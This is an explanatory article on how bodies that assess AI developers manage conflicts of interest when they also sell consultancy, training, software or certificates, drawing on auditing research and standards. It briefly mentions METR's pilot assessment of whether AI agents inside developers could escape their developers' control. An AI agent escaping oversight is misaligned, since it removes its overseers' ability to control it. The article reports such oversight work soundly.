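# Independence safeguards for bodies that assess AI organisations and also sell consultancy, products or certification

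## Who assesses AI organisations, and what else they sell

An assurance body examines another organisation's systems or practices and issues a conclusion on which outsiders rely. In artificial intelligence (AI), the assessed organisation is usually a company that develops models or one that builds products on them. The conclusion, or assurance output, may be a report, a rating, an opinion or a certificate. Many assurance bodies also sell non-assurance services, such as consultancy, training, software or internal audits. A body that sells these to an organisation it also assesses may end up judging its own advice, or may assess the organisation leniently to keep it as a customer. Independence safeguards are rules that reduce these risks, for example by banning certain sales or by requiring a waiting period between selling and assessing.

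The market for AI assurance is young. BSI (2025), the United Kingdom's national standards body, said that hundreds of British firms offer AI assurance and that AI developers themselves provide many of the services. BSI warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers in an announcement that was also selling its standard for bodies that certify AI management systems.

### Assessment, audit, certification and accreditation

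*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power used to train a model. It defines evaluation as measuring or analysing the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart do this when they test models before release, and they have found safety problems that developers then fixed. Assessment covers any activity that involves evaluation, verification or both. METR, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined whether AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) inside those companies might escape their developers' control (METR, *Why donate?*).

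An audit is a stricter kind of assessment. A qualified party uses evidence to systematically examine an organisation's records, technology and claims, so that others can trust that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Schellman, an American audit firm, audited Fieldguide, which sells AI agents to accountants. Some evaluators reject the term "audit" for their own work. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR says it never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

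ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, defines certification as an independent body's written assurance that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. Fieldguide's audit led to a certificate under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an insurance start-up. In accreditation, a recognised authority examines the certifier and confirms that it works to international rules. DNV's *ISO accreditation vs ISO certification* describes this as, in effect, certifying the certification body. In 2025 the United Kingdom Accreditation Service accredited BSI to certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. ISO publishes that standard but does not certify anyone or accredit certifiers, as its *How to verify an accredited certification* points out.

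"Assurance" is a looser term, which Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) use in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* for something wider than an audit. They describe an audit as looking mainly at outcomes after deployment and finding fault, while assurance also looks at how people built the system, continues throughout its life and helps them improve it. An assessor who gives this help is close to being a consultant, and may later have to judge a fix they recommended.

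Most of the people who rely on these conclusions do not pay for them. Brundage and colleagues list AI users, policymakers, investors and insurers among those who need to know whether a developer's safeguards exist. Public money funds the government institutes, and donors fund METR. In the commercial market, the assessed organisation normally chooses and pays the assurance body, and certifiers pay their accreditor.

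### The bodies and their other business

Non-profit evaluators sell the least. METR takes no money from AI companies, though it uses free tokens (the units in which companies meter the use of their models). It earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office on how to assess loss-of-control risks. This advice is a non-assurance service, but the customer is a public authority, not a company that METR might assess. Apollo Research, which also tests advanced models, has a broader business that includes a product arm.

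Specialist audit companies sell many kinds of assessment to the same clients. Schellman is an accounting firm, an ISO certification body and a licensed assessor for payment-card security and US government cloud services, and it invites clients to meet several compliance objectives through one assessor. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes the firm as an independent assessor only, with no consulting and no upselling. The menu on the same page lists Schellman Training. The claim about consulting may well hold, since an open course on a standard is much less troubling than advice on one client's controls, but "assessor only" does not mean that Schellman sells only assessments.

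Accounting firms are licensed and already subject to independence rules. According to Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, EY is adapting its reports on the controls of service companies and developing services that cover an AI system from development to retirement. The article presents accountants as well suited to this work, but its writer is employed by the American accountants' institute, which has an interest in that view. EY and the other "Big Four" firms also run large tax and consulting businesses, so one department can easily be advising a company on its AI while another hopes to examine it. The big firms are also customers of other assessors. BSI, for example, has certified KPMG Australia to ISO/IEC 42001.

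BSI is the clearest example of a certifier that also sells standards, training and consulting. Its *Annual Report & Accounts 2025* reports revenue of £748.9 million. Standards and related advice brought in £85.6 million, and consulting £62.0 million. The division that certifies management systems, and also sells training and internal audits, brought in £313.9 million. Product certification and testing, much of it for medical devices, brought in £287.4 million. For AI, a company can buy the ISO/IEC 42001 standard from BSI, send staff on a BSI course that prepares them for certification, and then apply to BSI for the certificate.

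In October 2025 BSI sold its digital trust consultancy, which advised on information security and compliance. The sale removed one obvious source of conflict, since the consulting BSI kept deals with workplace safety, the environment and supply chains. BSI said the team and its clients would be better off in a firm that specialised in such consulting, and did not present the sale as an independence measure. BSI has no shareholders, but it is still under pressure to earn because its work as the national standards body depends on profits from what it sells.

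Other certifiers refer clients to consultants. NQA sells ISO/IEC 42001 courses and offers clients who want more help access to a database of consultants, through what it calls an associate partner programme. NQA does not give the advice itself under this arrangement. Whether the arrangement is harmless depends on what the partners give NQA in return.

The newest kind of body is the insurer that writes its own standard. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC launched with $15 million in seed funding and a plan to build insurance, audits and certification together. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, states that outside auditors assess a client's controls, while AIUC runs recurring technical tests, reviews the material and issues the certificate. Schellman's account from April 2026 includes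 two earlier steps, in which AIUC looks for gaps in the client's policies and safeguards and then helps the client close them. Practice may have changed in the three months between the two descriptions, but if it has not, AIUC helps to build some of what it later tests.

The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser objects more broadly, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, that AIUC writes the framework, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. It also accredits its own auditors, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 relies on outside accreditation bodies. AIUC's founders reply that lax certification would hurt them because they would bear the losses on certified agents. This argument is persuasive where AIUC bears the loss, but it is much weaker for harms that a policy excludes and does not apply to certified clients that buy no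 insurance. AIUC discloses its commercial interest in third-party assurance, and it told the Board that certificates should never replace an institution's own judgement.

Klaimee, a smaller rival, promises to score, certify and insure a company's agent within 24 hours. It runs more than 100 test attacks on the agent and asks 30 questions about how the company governs it.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

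Kim and colleagues call an assessment "third-party" when the people who conduct it are outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. A firm can meet that definition and still have earned large consultancy fees from the same developer. Independence is a stronger condition, and accountants have defined it most fully. IESBA, the international board that sets ethics standards for accountants, distinguishes two kinds. Independence of mind, which others call independence in fact, means reaching a conclusion unaffected by anything that compromises professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding facts so significant that a reasonable and informed third party would probably conclude that the assessor's integrity or objectivity had suffered. This hypothetical third party need not be an accountant, but knows and understands the relevant facts.

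A scrupulous assessor with a large consulting contract may be independent in fact but not appear so, while a careless one with no business ties may appear independent. Since nobody can inspect an assessor's state of mind, most safeguards cover things outsiders can check, such as fees, contracts and dates.

IESBA sorts the dangers into five threats, which apply just as well to assessors of AI:

- A self-interest threat arises when a financial or other interest may improperly influence judgement. An assurance body that hopes to sell a developer monitoring software has such an interest in the developer's goodwill.
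- A self-review threat arises when assessors may not properly evaluate work that they or their colleagues did earlier and on which they must now rely. Testing safeguards that one's own team helped to write is the standard case.
- A familiarity threat comes from a long or close relationship that makes an assessor too sympathetic to the client or too accepting of its work. AIUC's chief executive, as Reinsurance News recounts, was an early employee of Anthropic. That would matter if AIUC assessed an Anthropic product, though a career history is no evidence of bias.
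- An advocacy threat arises when an assessor promotes a client's position so far that objectivity suffers, for example by arguing to a regulator that the client's model is safe and then assessing that model.
- An intimidation threat arises when pressure, real or perceived, deters an assessor from acting objectively. A developer can threaten to take repeat business elsewhere. It can also restrict access: Brundage and colleagues note that developers have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information.

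One relationship can create several threats, and IESBA requires accountants to consider their combined effect. When a threat is too high, the accountant must remove its cause, apply a safeguard that reduces it to an acceptable level, or decline or end the work. If no safeguard is strong enough, the accountant must decline. The code binds accountants, and many AI evaluators are not accountants. However, its approach also applies outside company accounts. A second volume of IESBA's *2025 Handbook of the International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* (2025) contains independence standards for sustainability assurance.

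### Why a certificate is also a product

Certification, like consultancy, can threaten an assessor's independence, because assurance bodies sell certificates and earn money from them for years. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit, first of the documents and then of how the system works in practice. The resulting certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year. AIUC-1 involves an annual audit and quarterly technical retests. A certifier that turns an applicant down keeps the fee for the first audit but may lose the fees for all the later ones.

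Clients buy certificates largely because they help to win business. DNV, a certifier, says ISO certification can be a "ticket for trade". Fieldguide (2026) announced its AIUC-1 certificate in a press release as a first for audit and advisory platforms. Certifiers also encourage the demand. In BSI's own research, 54% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation had validated them, and BSI cites this as proof of the part it can play.

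An assessor can also sell the same client more than one certificate. Schellman recommends ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 as a pair, advises readers which to pursue first, and audits against both. When it became the first AIUC-1 auditor, it told clients that the partnership gave them a fuller suite of AI certifications. A body that assesses a developer may therefore have a certificate to sell it later, and a harsh report could lose that sale. A body that owns the standard also benefits because each new certificate makes the standard better known. Assessors do have a reputational reason to be strict, because buyers will stop valuing a certificate that nobody fails to get, but buyers may take years to notice.

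### An invented body and its client

Suppose that an assurance body earns $10 million a year, as follows.

| Source of income | Amount a year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments | $4 million | 40% |
| Consultancy | $3 million | 30% |
| Monitoring software | $2 million | 20% |
| Training | $1 million | 10% |

One AI developer paid this body $0.9 million for readiness consultancy (help preparing for an assessment), which ended on 31 March 2026. It also paid $0.3 million for training that the body designed specifically for it, which ended on 30 June 2026. The developer now wants the body to assess it.

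The two contracts are worth $1.2 million in total. If both fell within one year's income, the developer supplied 12% of the body's income and 30% of its consultancy income. That is a self-interest threat even without the assessment fee. The consultancy creates a self-review threat, because the assessors would be examining policies and controls that their colleagues helped to prepare. The training may create another if the assessment covers the competence of the staff who took it, and months of working together may have created a familiarity threat. The software business gives the body a reason to stay on good terms with the developer whatever the assessors find. A waiting period counted from the end of the training would expire three months later than one counted from the end of the consultancy.

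## Whether selling other services biases an assessment

An assurance body that has earned $1.2 million from a developer has a motive to be lenient with it, but that does not prove that its assessments suffer. Most of the evidence comes from auditors of company accounts, because many countries require companies to disclose what they pay their auditor for the audit and for other services. Researchers have mostly not found that higher fees for other services go with worse audits, but they have more often found that investors trust those audits less. The first finding relies on weak measures, though, and some of the exceptions to it involve situations that AI assessors are likely to face.

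### How a sale could affect a conclusion

The simplest way selling other services can bias an assessment is by making the assessor afraid of losing income. Suppose an assessor drafts a finding that a developer's monitoring of its AI agents does not work. The developer objects and mentions that it is reviewing its consultancy contracts. The assessor's managers infer that they could lose work and ask for softer wording. If a harsh report raised the chance of losing $1.2 million a year by 25 percentage points, it would cost the assessor an expected $300,000 a year. The managers would weigh that against the damage to the assessor's reputation if someone later exposed the softened finding.

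*The Impact of Auditor-Provided Non-Audit Services on Audit Quality* (Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano, 2023) describes two economic models of this pressure. In one, an audit firm charges less than cost in its first year and recovers the loss from later audits, so the client can threaten to leave before the firm has recovered it. Consultancy strengthens the threat if the firm's knowledge of the client makes later audits cheaper to carry out and so more profitable. In the other model, managers who want a lenient audit use consultancy fees as a side payment that looks legitimate.

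Assessors can be reluctant to fault their own organisation's advice even when the client puts no pressure on them. If an assessor's colleagues designed a developer's incident-reporting procedure, finding that the procedure fails also means finding that they advised badly, and the developer might ask for its money back. Assessors can also be biased without intending it, because those who share their colleagues' training and assumptions may never think to test what those colleagues took for granted.

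An assessor may also hope to sell other services to a client that currently buys none. This is hard to detect from outside, since a list of past fees will not show it. It matters most where the person who signs the report earns a bonus for bringing in new business.

Assessors can be biased even when they sincerely believe they are being fair. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested this in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*. Participants received the same information about a company and valued it while acting for one side of a sale, some of them as auditors. Their valuations favoured the side they served, even when they gave private estimates and stood to gain from accuracy, which suggests that they believed their own biased figures. If professional assessors behave similarly, telling them to be honest will do little. The experiment did not test whether also selling consultancy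 to that side increases the bias.

A body can also neglect its assessments without favouring anyone, because the other business takes up its managers' attention. *When fee-pressured audit offices focus on non-audit services, financial statements suffer*, from Mendoza College of Business, describes a study of fees and misstated accounts at 561 American audit offices from 2004 to 2013. Offices under pressure to charge less for audits appeared to concentrate more on other services, and the quality of their audits fell when they did. Banning an office from selling consultancy to its own audit clients would not remove this problem, because work for other clients could also distract its managers.

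### Evidence from company audits

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002). They used the first fee disclosures that American companies made in early 2001, when a new rule from the stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), required them. More than 95% of the 3,074 non-financial companies in their sample bought other services from their auditor, and these services made up about half of what the average company paid its auditor. The SEC had believed that only about a quarter of audit clients bought such services.

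Frankel and colleagues looked for earnings management, the use of accounting choices to reach a profit target, often without breaking any rule. Companies that paid high non-audit fees were more likely to match analysts' profit forecasts or beat them by one cent a share, and less likely to fall just short. The researchers also ranked companies by the share of non-audit fees in their total payments to the auditor. Moving from the bottom quarter to the top raised a typical company's chance of matching or just beating the forecast by 8%, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*. High-fee companies also had larger discretionary accruals, which are gaps between profit and cash that a statistical model of the industry does not predict. But they were no more likely than others to report a slight rise in profit over the previous year.

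Other researchers then struggled to reproduce the result. *Non-audit service fees and audit quality* (Lim and Tan, 2008) cites two teams that published contrary findings in 2003. In Lim and Tan's own 3,498 annual company observations from 2000 and 2001, non-audit fees were unrelated to whether companies just met forecasts. Knowledge at Wharton's *Do Accountants Who Act as Consultants Take Greater Care or Cut Corners?* reports that a Wharton team, using more than 5,000 such observations, found a harmful link when it measured non-audit fees as a share of total fees. The link reversed when the team used other measures of the client's importance to the auditor.

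DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, tested whether auditors who earned more from other services issued fewer going-concern opinions, which warn readers that a company may not survive. Such a warning can make borrowing much harder, so a struggling company has good reason to press its auditor to leave it out. They found no significant link between these fees and the opinions, even when they looked at unexpectedly high fees and allowed for the possibility that fees and opinions influence each other. Lim and Tan also found no significant link on average, using 1,692 annual observations of financially distressed companies.

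The type of service may matter more than the total. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements*, studied companies that had to correct accounts they had already published. They compared the fees of companies that restated with those of similar companies that did not, for the years 1995 to 2000. Kinney and colleagues found the following:

| Service bought from the auditor | Link with restatements |
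|---|---|
| Design of financial information systems | No significant increase |
| Internal audit | No significant increase |
| Tax services | Fewer restatements |
| Unspecified other services | More restatements |

The first two results are awkward for regulators. An auditor whose colleagues designed the accounting system is a textbook case of self-review, and the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the energy company Enron collapsed, banned auditors from selling this service to audit clients. The harmful category was small, at 4.6% of total fees in the sample according to Lim and Tan, and most of the significant results came from larger companies.

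Research on future fees gives stronger support for concern. *Future Nonaudit Service Fees and Audit Quality* (Causholli, Chambers and Payne, 2014) examined clients that bought few non-audit services in one year and more in the next. Before the 2002 Act, auditors who were about to gain this business allowed more earnings management, as measured by discretionary accruals and the relabelling of ordinary costs as one-off items. The effect was especially strong in companies with strong incentives to manage their earnings. Research Magazine's *Future Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* (2016) reports that the researchers suspected two causes, contracts under negotiation during the audit and pay schemes that rewarded partners for winning them. The study is especially relevant to a body that assesses a developer cheaply in the hope of selling it software later, because the fees for the year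 of the assessment could show no sign of a conflict.

The effect disappeared after 2002, and Quick and colleagues report the same pattern in several other studies. The new law may have worked, but auditors may also have become more careful because one of the world's largest audit firms had just collapsed. The two explanations are hard to separate using the data.

Quick and colleagues reviewed 124 studies published from 1985 to 2022 and found no clear evidence that non-audit fees lower actual audit quality. Of the 19 studies they list on going-concern opinions, ten found no significant effect and four found harm. In the other five, the result depended on the service, the auditor or the period. The 14 studies of qualified opinions, in which the auditor objects to something in the accounts, found harm more often. Six found harm, six found no main effect, one was weakly favourable and one was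 mixed. Most British studies found harm, but most of those from the United States, Australia and New Zealand did not.

### What investors believe

Independence in appearance fares worse: most of the studies in the same review that look at investors' and lenders' perceptions found a negative effect.

In 2014 the European Union restricted the other services that auditors can sell to the banks, insurers and listed companies they audit. The rules, which applied from 2016, banned some services and capped fees for the rest at 70% of the average audit fee over the previous three years. Friedrich, Quick and Schmidt, in *Auditor-provided non-audit services and perceived audit quality*, examined listed German companies from 2009 to 2019. They reasoned that investors who distrust an audit will demand a higher return. A rise in non-audit fees from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with a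 cost of equity 0.39 percentage points higher and a cost of debt 0.22 points higher. On a €100 million loan, the higher cost of debt would add €220,000 in interest each year.

Friedrich and colleagues found no significant effect before the EU acted. The effect appeared among both shareholders and lenders after the law passed but before the restrictions applied. Once they applied, it persisted only among lenders. The debate may have alerted investors to a real problem or merely persuaded them that there was one. An earlier German study had found lower actual audit quality in the years when investors seemed unconcerned, so investors' concern is not a reliable guide to where the harm is.

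The restrictions changed what companies bought. ECMI's *Study on the Audit Directive* counts 234 companies that exceeded the fee cap in 2015, more than half of which were below it by 2018. In 2023, Quick and colleagues still listed it as an open question whether audits had improved as a result.

### Why the studies disagree

Nobody can observe audit quality directly, so researchers use imperfect indirect measures. A company may have unusual accruals because its business is unusual, or beat a forecast by selling more goods. Restatements are more direct evidence of a bad audit, and auditors and investors in one survey rated them the best public sign of one. But restatements are rare, which makes modest effects hard to detect. Going-concern opinions can mislead because an auditor may warn about a company that survives or stay silent about one that fails.

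In *Audit Firm Tenure, Non‐Audit Services, and Internal Assessments of Audit Quality*, Bell, Causholli and Knechel (2015) measured audit quality using one large firm's internal reviews of 265 American audits, rather than indirect measures. They found no link on average between non-audit fees and quality, but higher fees were associated with better audits of companies registered with the SEC and worse audits of private companies. This may be because regulators and investors watch registered companies more closely. AI developers are often private, so the result for private companies may be more relevant to them. The reviewers worked for the firm and may have overlooked the same problems as its auditors.

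Fees are also a poor measure of temptation. A $1 million tax contract may matter little to a global firm but a great deal to the partner whose bonus depends on it. Fee totals have also changed in meaning, because the 2002 Act removed several of the most troubling services from them. In *Is non-audit services a suitable proxy for auditor independence*, Anandarajan, Kleinman and Palmon question whether researchers should keep using these fees as a proxy for independence.

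The main difficulty is that companies choose what to buy and from whom. A badly run company may need more consultancy and also produce worse accounts, which would make harmless consultancy look harmful. A cautious company may refuse to buy anything else from its auditor and also keep careful books, which would have the same effect. If auditors decline to sell to their riskiest clients, consultancy can instead look less harmful than it is. Statistical controls help only with differences that researchers can measure. Random assignment would solve this, but the best-known randomised experiment on auditors, in the Indian state of Gujarat, changed who chose and paid them and did not vary what else they sold.

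Selling other services could make an auditor less independent without changing even a perfect measure of audit quality. Accountants usually define audit quality as the chance that an auditor both discovers a problem and reports it. If consultancy raised the chance of discovery from 60% to 75% but lowered the chance of reporting a discovered problem from 90% to 72%, the auditor would still report 54% of all problems. A study of outcomes would find no effect, although the share of all problems that the auditor discovered but concealed would have risen from 6% to 21%.

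Journals are less likely to publish studies that find no effect, and researchers may try several analyses until one gives a significant result. Quick and colleagues think this makes it even more likely that selling other services has no robust relationship with actual audit quality. That is a fair conclusion about the average effect, but the average combines tax advice, system design and valuation work, so it is weak evidence about any one of them.

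### The case for allowing assessors to advise

Supporters of combined services argue that advising a client teaches assessors things they would otherwise miss, an effect accountants call knowledge spillover. An assessor who has helped a developer plan its incident response knows which teams keep the logs, which systems staff avoid using and where practice differs from the written policy. An outsider with three weeks and a list of documents may discover none of this. Separating the two kinds of work also makes the client pay twice for someone to learn how it operates.

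Lim and Tan found some evidence that selling other services can improve an audit when the auditor specialises in the client's industry. Specialists who sold more of these services were more likely to issue going-concern warnings to distressed clients, but non-specialists were not. Specialists may learn more from consultancy, or they may have a more valuable reputation to protect, and the study cannot fully separate these explanations. Lim and Tan found no similar benefit in discretionary accruals.

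In *The Effect of Non-Audit Fees and Industry Specialization*, Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange studied 1,791 Australian companies that were in financial difficulty or had received a going-concern warning between 2004 and 2013. Auditors with higher non-audit fees issued fewer warnings, as critics would predict, but their decisions were more accurate. They were less likely to warn about companies that survived and less likely to miss companies that failed. A lower number of warnings therefore does not by itself show that the fees biased the auditors.

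Advice may also remove a problem before the assessment begins. Quick and colleagues describe an American study in which companies that bought tax services from their auditor disclosed fewer serious weaknesses in their financial controls. The researchers concluded that the companies had fixed the weaknesses in time and that the auditors had not hidden them. An AI developer that buys readiness consultancy from its assessor and then passes the assessment may likewise have become safer, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it did or the assessor was lenient.

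Some defenders go further and say that selling other services can improve an audit. The European Accounting Association published a summary of a 2022 paper whose author argues that clients can use other contracts to reward auditors, who then put more effort into the audit. This argument depends on the client wanting a thorough audit, as a board that fears hidden losses may. A developer that needs a certificate to close a sale may reward speed instead.

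How much knowledge carries over is also in doubt. Lim and Tan acknowledge that tests of spillover give mixed results, and cite a study of one accounting firm's billing records that cast doubt on the idea. Tax work is the most common example of a beneficial service, but the American Accounting Association's *Tax Non-Audit Services and Client Income Tax Estimation Error* describes research in which clients that bought more tax services made larger errors in estimating their tax expense.

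In an article for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, Palmrose, who co-wrote the restatement study, and a co-author criticised the SEC for signalling to companies that large non-audit fees alone indicate a lack of independence. Palmrose held a professorship named after PricewaterhouseCoopers, one of the firms with most to lose from the rule. The objection is still partly right, because the size of a fee does not show whether the assessor must judge its own work.

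### Enron and Brumadinho

Enron went bankrupt in 2001 after accounting irregularities came to light. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from the audit in 2000 and $27 million from other services. Andersen expected its total fees to almost double, to about $100 million a year, according to the law-review article *Auditor Independence*.

Andersen gave way to Enron on at least one occasion. *Accounting's Big Lie*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), draws on Andersen's testimony to Congress and reports that its auditors proposed $51 million of corrections to Enron's 1997 accounts, which would have cut the year's income from $105 million to $54 million. Enron declined to make them, and Andersen approved the accounts anyway. The auditors had found the problem but did not insist that Enron correct it, which is the stage where independence matters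 most.

It is less certain why they gave way. Critics alleged that Andersen wanted to protect its consultancy income, but the audit fee alone was a strong motive, and the lead partner's career depended on keeping Enron as a client. In 2005 the US Supreme Court overturned Andersen's criminal conviction, which concerned the destruction of documents, without deciding whether a conflict of interest had affected the audit. Other services made up 52% of Enron's payments to Andersen, close to the average in Frankel and colleagues' sample, so a screen of American companies for unusual fee ratios would probably have missed Enron.

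The Brumadinho case concerns safety certification, which is closer to AI assessment. On 25 January 2019 a dam holding mining waste collapsed at a Brazilian mine owned by the company Vale, killing 270 people. The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had declared the dam stable in 2018. Its engineers had calculated a safety factor of 1.09 for one type of failure, meaning the dam's estimated strength exceeded the load by only 9%. Experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3.

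Journalists later reported an email from May 2018 in which a TÜV SÜD engineer expected the dam to fail the stability test and Vale to press the firm to sign anyway. In January 2020 Brazilian prosecutors charged both companies and 16 individuals. They alleged that the companies had concealed the dam's condition and that TÜV SÜD had a commercial interest in further work from Vale. TÜV SÜD has denied legal responsibility for the collapse. The declaration, the calculation and the deaths are documented, but the claim that TÜV SÜD signed to win contracts is the prosecutors' allegation. As with Enron, the certifier could have faced the same pressure even if it had sold the client nothing but certification.

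### Evidence on AI assessors

The studies of fees and audit quality described above all concern company accounts, so they support conclusions about AI assessment only by analogy. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, from aviation to medical software, to work out who should assess advanced AI. They say that auditors tend to be lenient when the client selects them, because they want to be selected again. They base this judgement on the existing auditing literature, and did not measure how well the regimes worked or test what caused the differences between them.

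AI assessment may well be more prone to bias than modern financial auditing. Assessors of AI have fewer settled standards and so rely more on judgement, which leaves more room for both deliberate leniency and unconscious bias. The reassuring audit studies come largely from countries where regulators inspect auditors and investors can sue them. In the United States after 2002, the law had already banned several of the most worrying services. An AI assurance body that sells readiness consultancy, monitoring software and certificates to the same developer operates under far weaker constraints, and is in some ways closer to an American audit firm of the 1990s.

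The spillover argument may also be stronger for AI, because developers' internal systems change quickly and few people outside the companies understand them well. But an assessor can gain much of that understanding through longer assessments and better access, without selling the developer anything else.

To test for bias directly, researchers would need records of what each developer paid its assessor for every service, including contracts signed in the year after the assessment. They would also need an independent check on the conclusions, such as a second assessor with no commercial ties repeating a random sample of the tests.

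## Deciding which services may be sold to an assessed organisation

Most rules on what else an assessor may sell are based on the type of service, not the size of the fee. Few of these rules bind AI assessors directly, but an assurance body can borrow from them when it writes its own.

### Sorting the services

The body starts by listing every service that it, its subsidiaries and its sister companies sell or give away. It should list individual services, not departments, because one "advisory" team may both run open webinars and design a developer's safety tests. Free work is included because an adviser who charged nothing can be just as reluctant to find fault with their own advice.

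For each service, the body then asks whether the assessment would examine the results of that service, such as policies, software, test findings that managers relied on, or the competence of staff the body trained. The answer depends on the scope of the assessment as well as on the service. For example, if the body built a developer's staff-expenses system, an assessment of information security might examine that system, but a test of whether the developer's chatbot gives bad medical advice would not.

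If the assessors would have to judge the results, the body forbids the service. If the link is indirect or arguable, it allows the service with safeguards. It allows a service freely when every customer gets the same thing and the service leaves nothing for the assessors to examine. For the invented body and its developer, the decisions might be:

| Service | Would the assessment examine its results? | Decision |
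|---|---|---|
| Readiness consultancy for the developer | Yes, the policies and controls it helped to prepare | Forbid |
| Training designed for the developer | Yes, if the scope includes staff competence | Forbid |
| Monitoring software that the developer uses as a safeguard | Yes | Forbid |
| Monitoring software sold only to other companies | Not directly, but the developer may use a rival product | Allow with safeguards |
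| Open course on a published standard | No | Allow freely |

For the middle category, the body can use a procedure from ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems (the policies, roles and routines by which an organisation runs part of its work). NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a checklist from India's national accreditor of certifiers, reproduces the text. A certifier must document each threat to its impartiality, show how it removes or reduces the threat, and record the risk that remains. Top management must then decide whether that risk is acceptable. As part of the process, the certifier must consult interested parties, such as clients, regulators or consumer groups, and no single interest may dominate. Some threats are too serious to handle this way. For example, a certifier may not certify its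 own wholly owned subsidiary.

Asking whether a body would have to assess the results of its own service identifies self-review threats, but it misses some self-interest threats. A body that earned $3 million a year translating a developer's marketing would not be assessing its own work, but it would still have that income to lose. Limits on income from any one client address this threat.

### How far a ban can reach

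The broadest rule bans a service for every customer. Clause 5.2.5 of ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids a certifier, any other part of its legal entity and any entity it controls to "offer or provide" management system consultancy. Consultancy here means taking part in establishing, implementing or maintaining a management system, for example by writing procedures or giving specific advice. Accreditors read the clause broadly. European Accreditation concluded in *Question 41.1 Impartiality, Cl. 5.2.5 of ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* (2021) that it also forbids certifiers to help laboratories and other assessment bodies meet the standards for their own accreditation. A certifier may still explain its findings and clarify what a standard requires.

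Outsiders can check a total ban by reading a body's website, because offering the service is itself a breach. The ban also removes the hope of selling consultancy to a client after the assessment. The American research on future fees linked that hope to lenient audits before 2002. But clause 5.2.5 covers only entities that the certifier controls, not its parent or sister companies. If a client bought consultancy from one of those, another clause treats the purchase as a significant threat and recommends a waiting period. One group can therefore own both a certifier and a consultancy. Clause 5.2.5 is also limited to management systems, so a certifier could argue that it doesn't prohibit selling a developer a content filter.

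A client ban forbids services only to the organisations that the body assesses. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 for bodies that certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001, introduced one (ISO/IEC, 2025). Under clause 5.2.2, these bodies may not provide their certification clients with consulting for management systems related to AI, information security, data protection or risk management. On its own, this rule would let a body advise one company and certify another, but the total ban in ISO/IEC 17021-1 still applies and prevents this. The clause mainly settles doubtful cases, such as a certifier that acts as a client's external data protection officer.

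A client ban is harder for outsiders to check because they must know who the clients are. Brundage and colleagues note that AI assessments usually take place under confidential contracts, and that the evaluator's identity sometimes stays secret. A client ban also needs a waiting period to be effective, because a company that buys advice this year may want an assessment next year.

A subject-matter ban is narrower still, forbidding only services related to what the assessors examine. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) uses this design in Article 37, which requires very large online platforms and search engines to commission independent audits of their compliance. A firm that audits a platform's accounts can therefore also audit how the platform handles illegal content.

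In their pure forms, the three designs treat the same advice differently:

| Advice | Total ban | Client ban | Subject-matter ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI policy, for a company the body never assesses | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Workplace safety, for a developer whose AI the body assesses | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Incident reporting, for a developer whose incident reporting the body assesses | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

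Broad bans reduce the client's choice of assessor. This can be a problem even in financial auditing, which has far more practitioners. Thomson Reuters reported in *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* that one company's audit committee had told the SEC's chief accountant it had no choice of auditor. A developer that had taken advice from three of the few qualified AI assessors might have nobody left to assess it.

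When an assessment covers a whole company, a subject-matter ban lets the body sell that company little more than a client ban would. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors of advanced AI examine a developer's digital systems, computing hardware and governance together, because risk can arise from how they interact. In such an audit, the body must assess almost everything it could usefully advise on. A subject-matter ban works better for a narrow assessment with a written scope, such as a test of one model for one kind of misuse. A body that assesses whole organisations should adopt at least a client ban, and if it can support itself on assessment fees, it has little reason not to adopt a total ban on consultancy.

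### What a certifier of AI management systems may do

ISO/IEC 42006 contains examples of both acceptable and conflicting work, as NABCB sets out. A certifier may:

- teach on publicly available courses about AI management systems or auditing, if it provides only generic and publicly available information;
- carry out preparatory work whose sole purpose is to settle the scope of the audit and whether the client is ready for it;
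- identify opportunities for improvement that become evident during an audit, without recommending specific solutions.

It may not:

- sell company-specific advice as a consultancy service;
- do work that takes the form of an audit, leads to forbidden advice or justifies a shorter certification audit;
- recommend specific solutions for the client's AI management system, its AI systems, or AI-specific processes, services and products;
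- carry out internal audits for a client that it is to certify.

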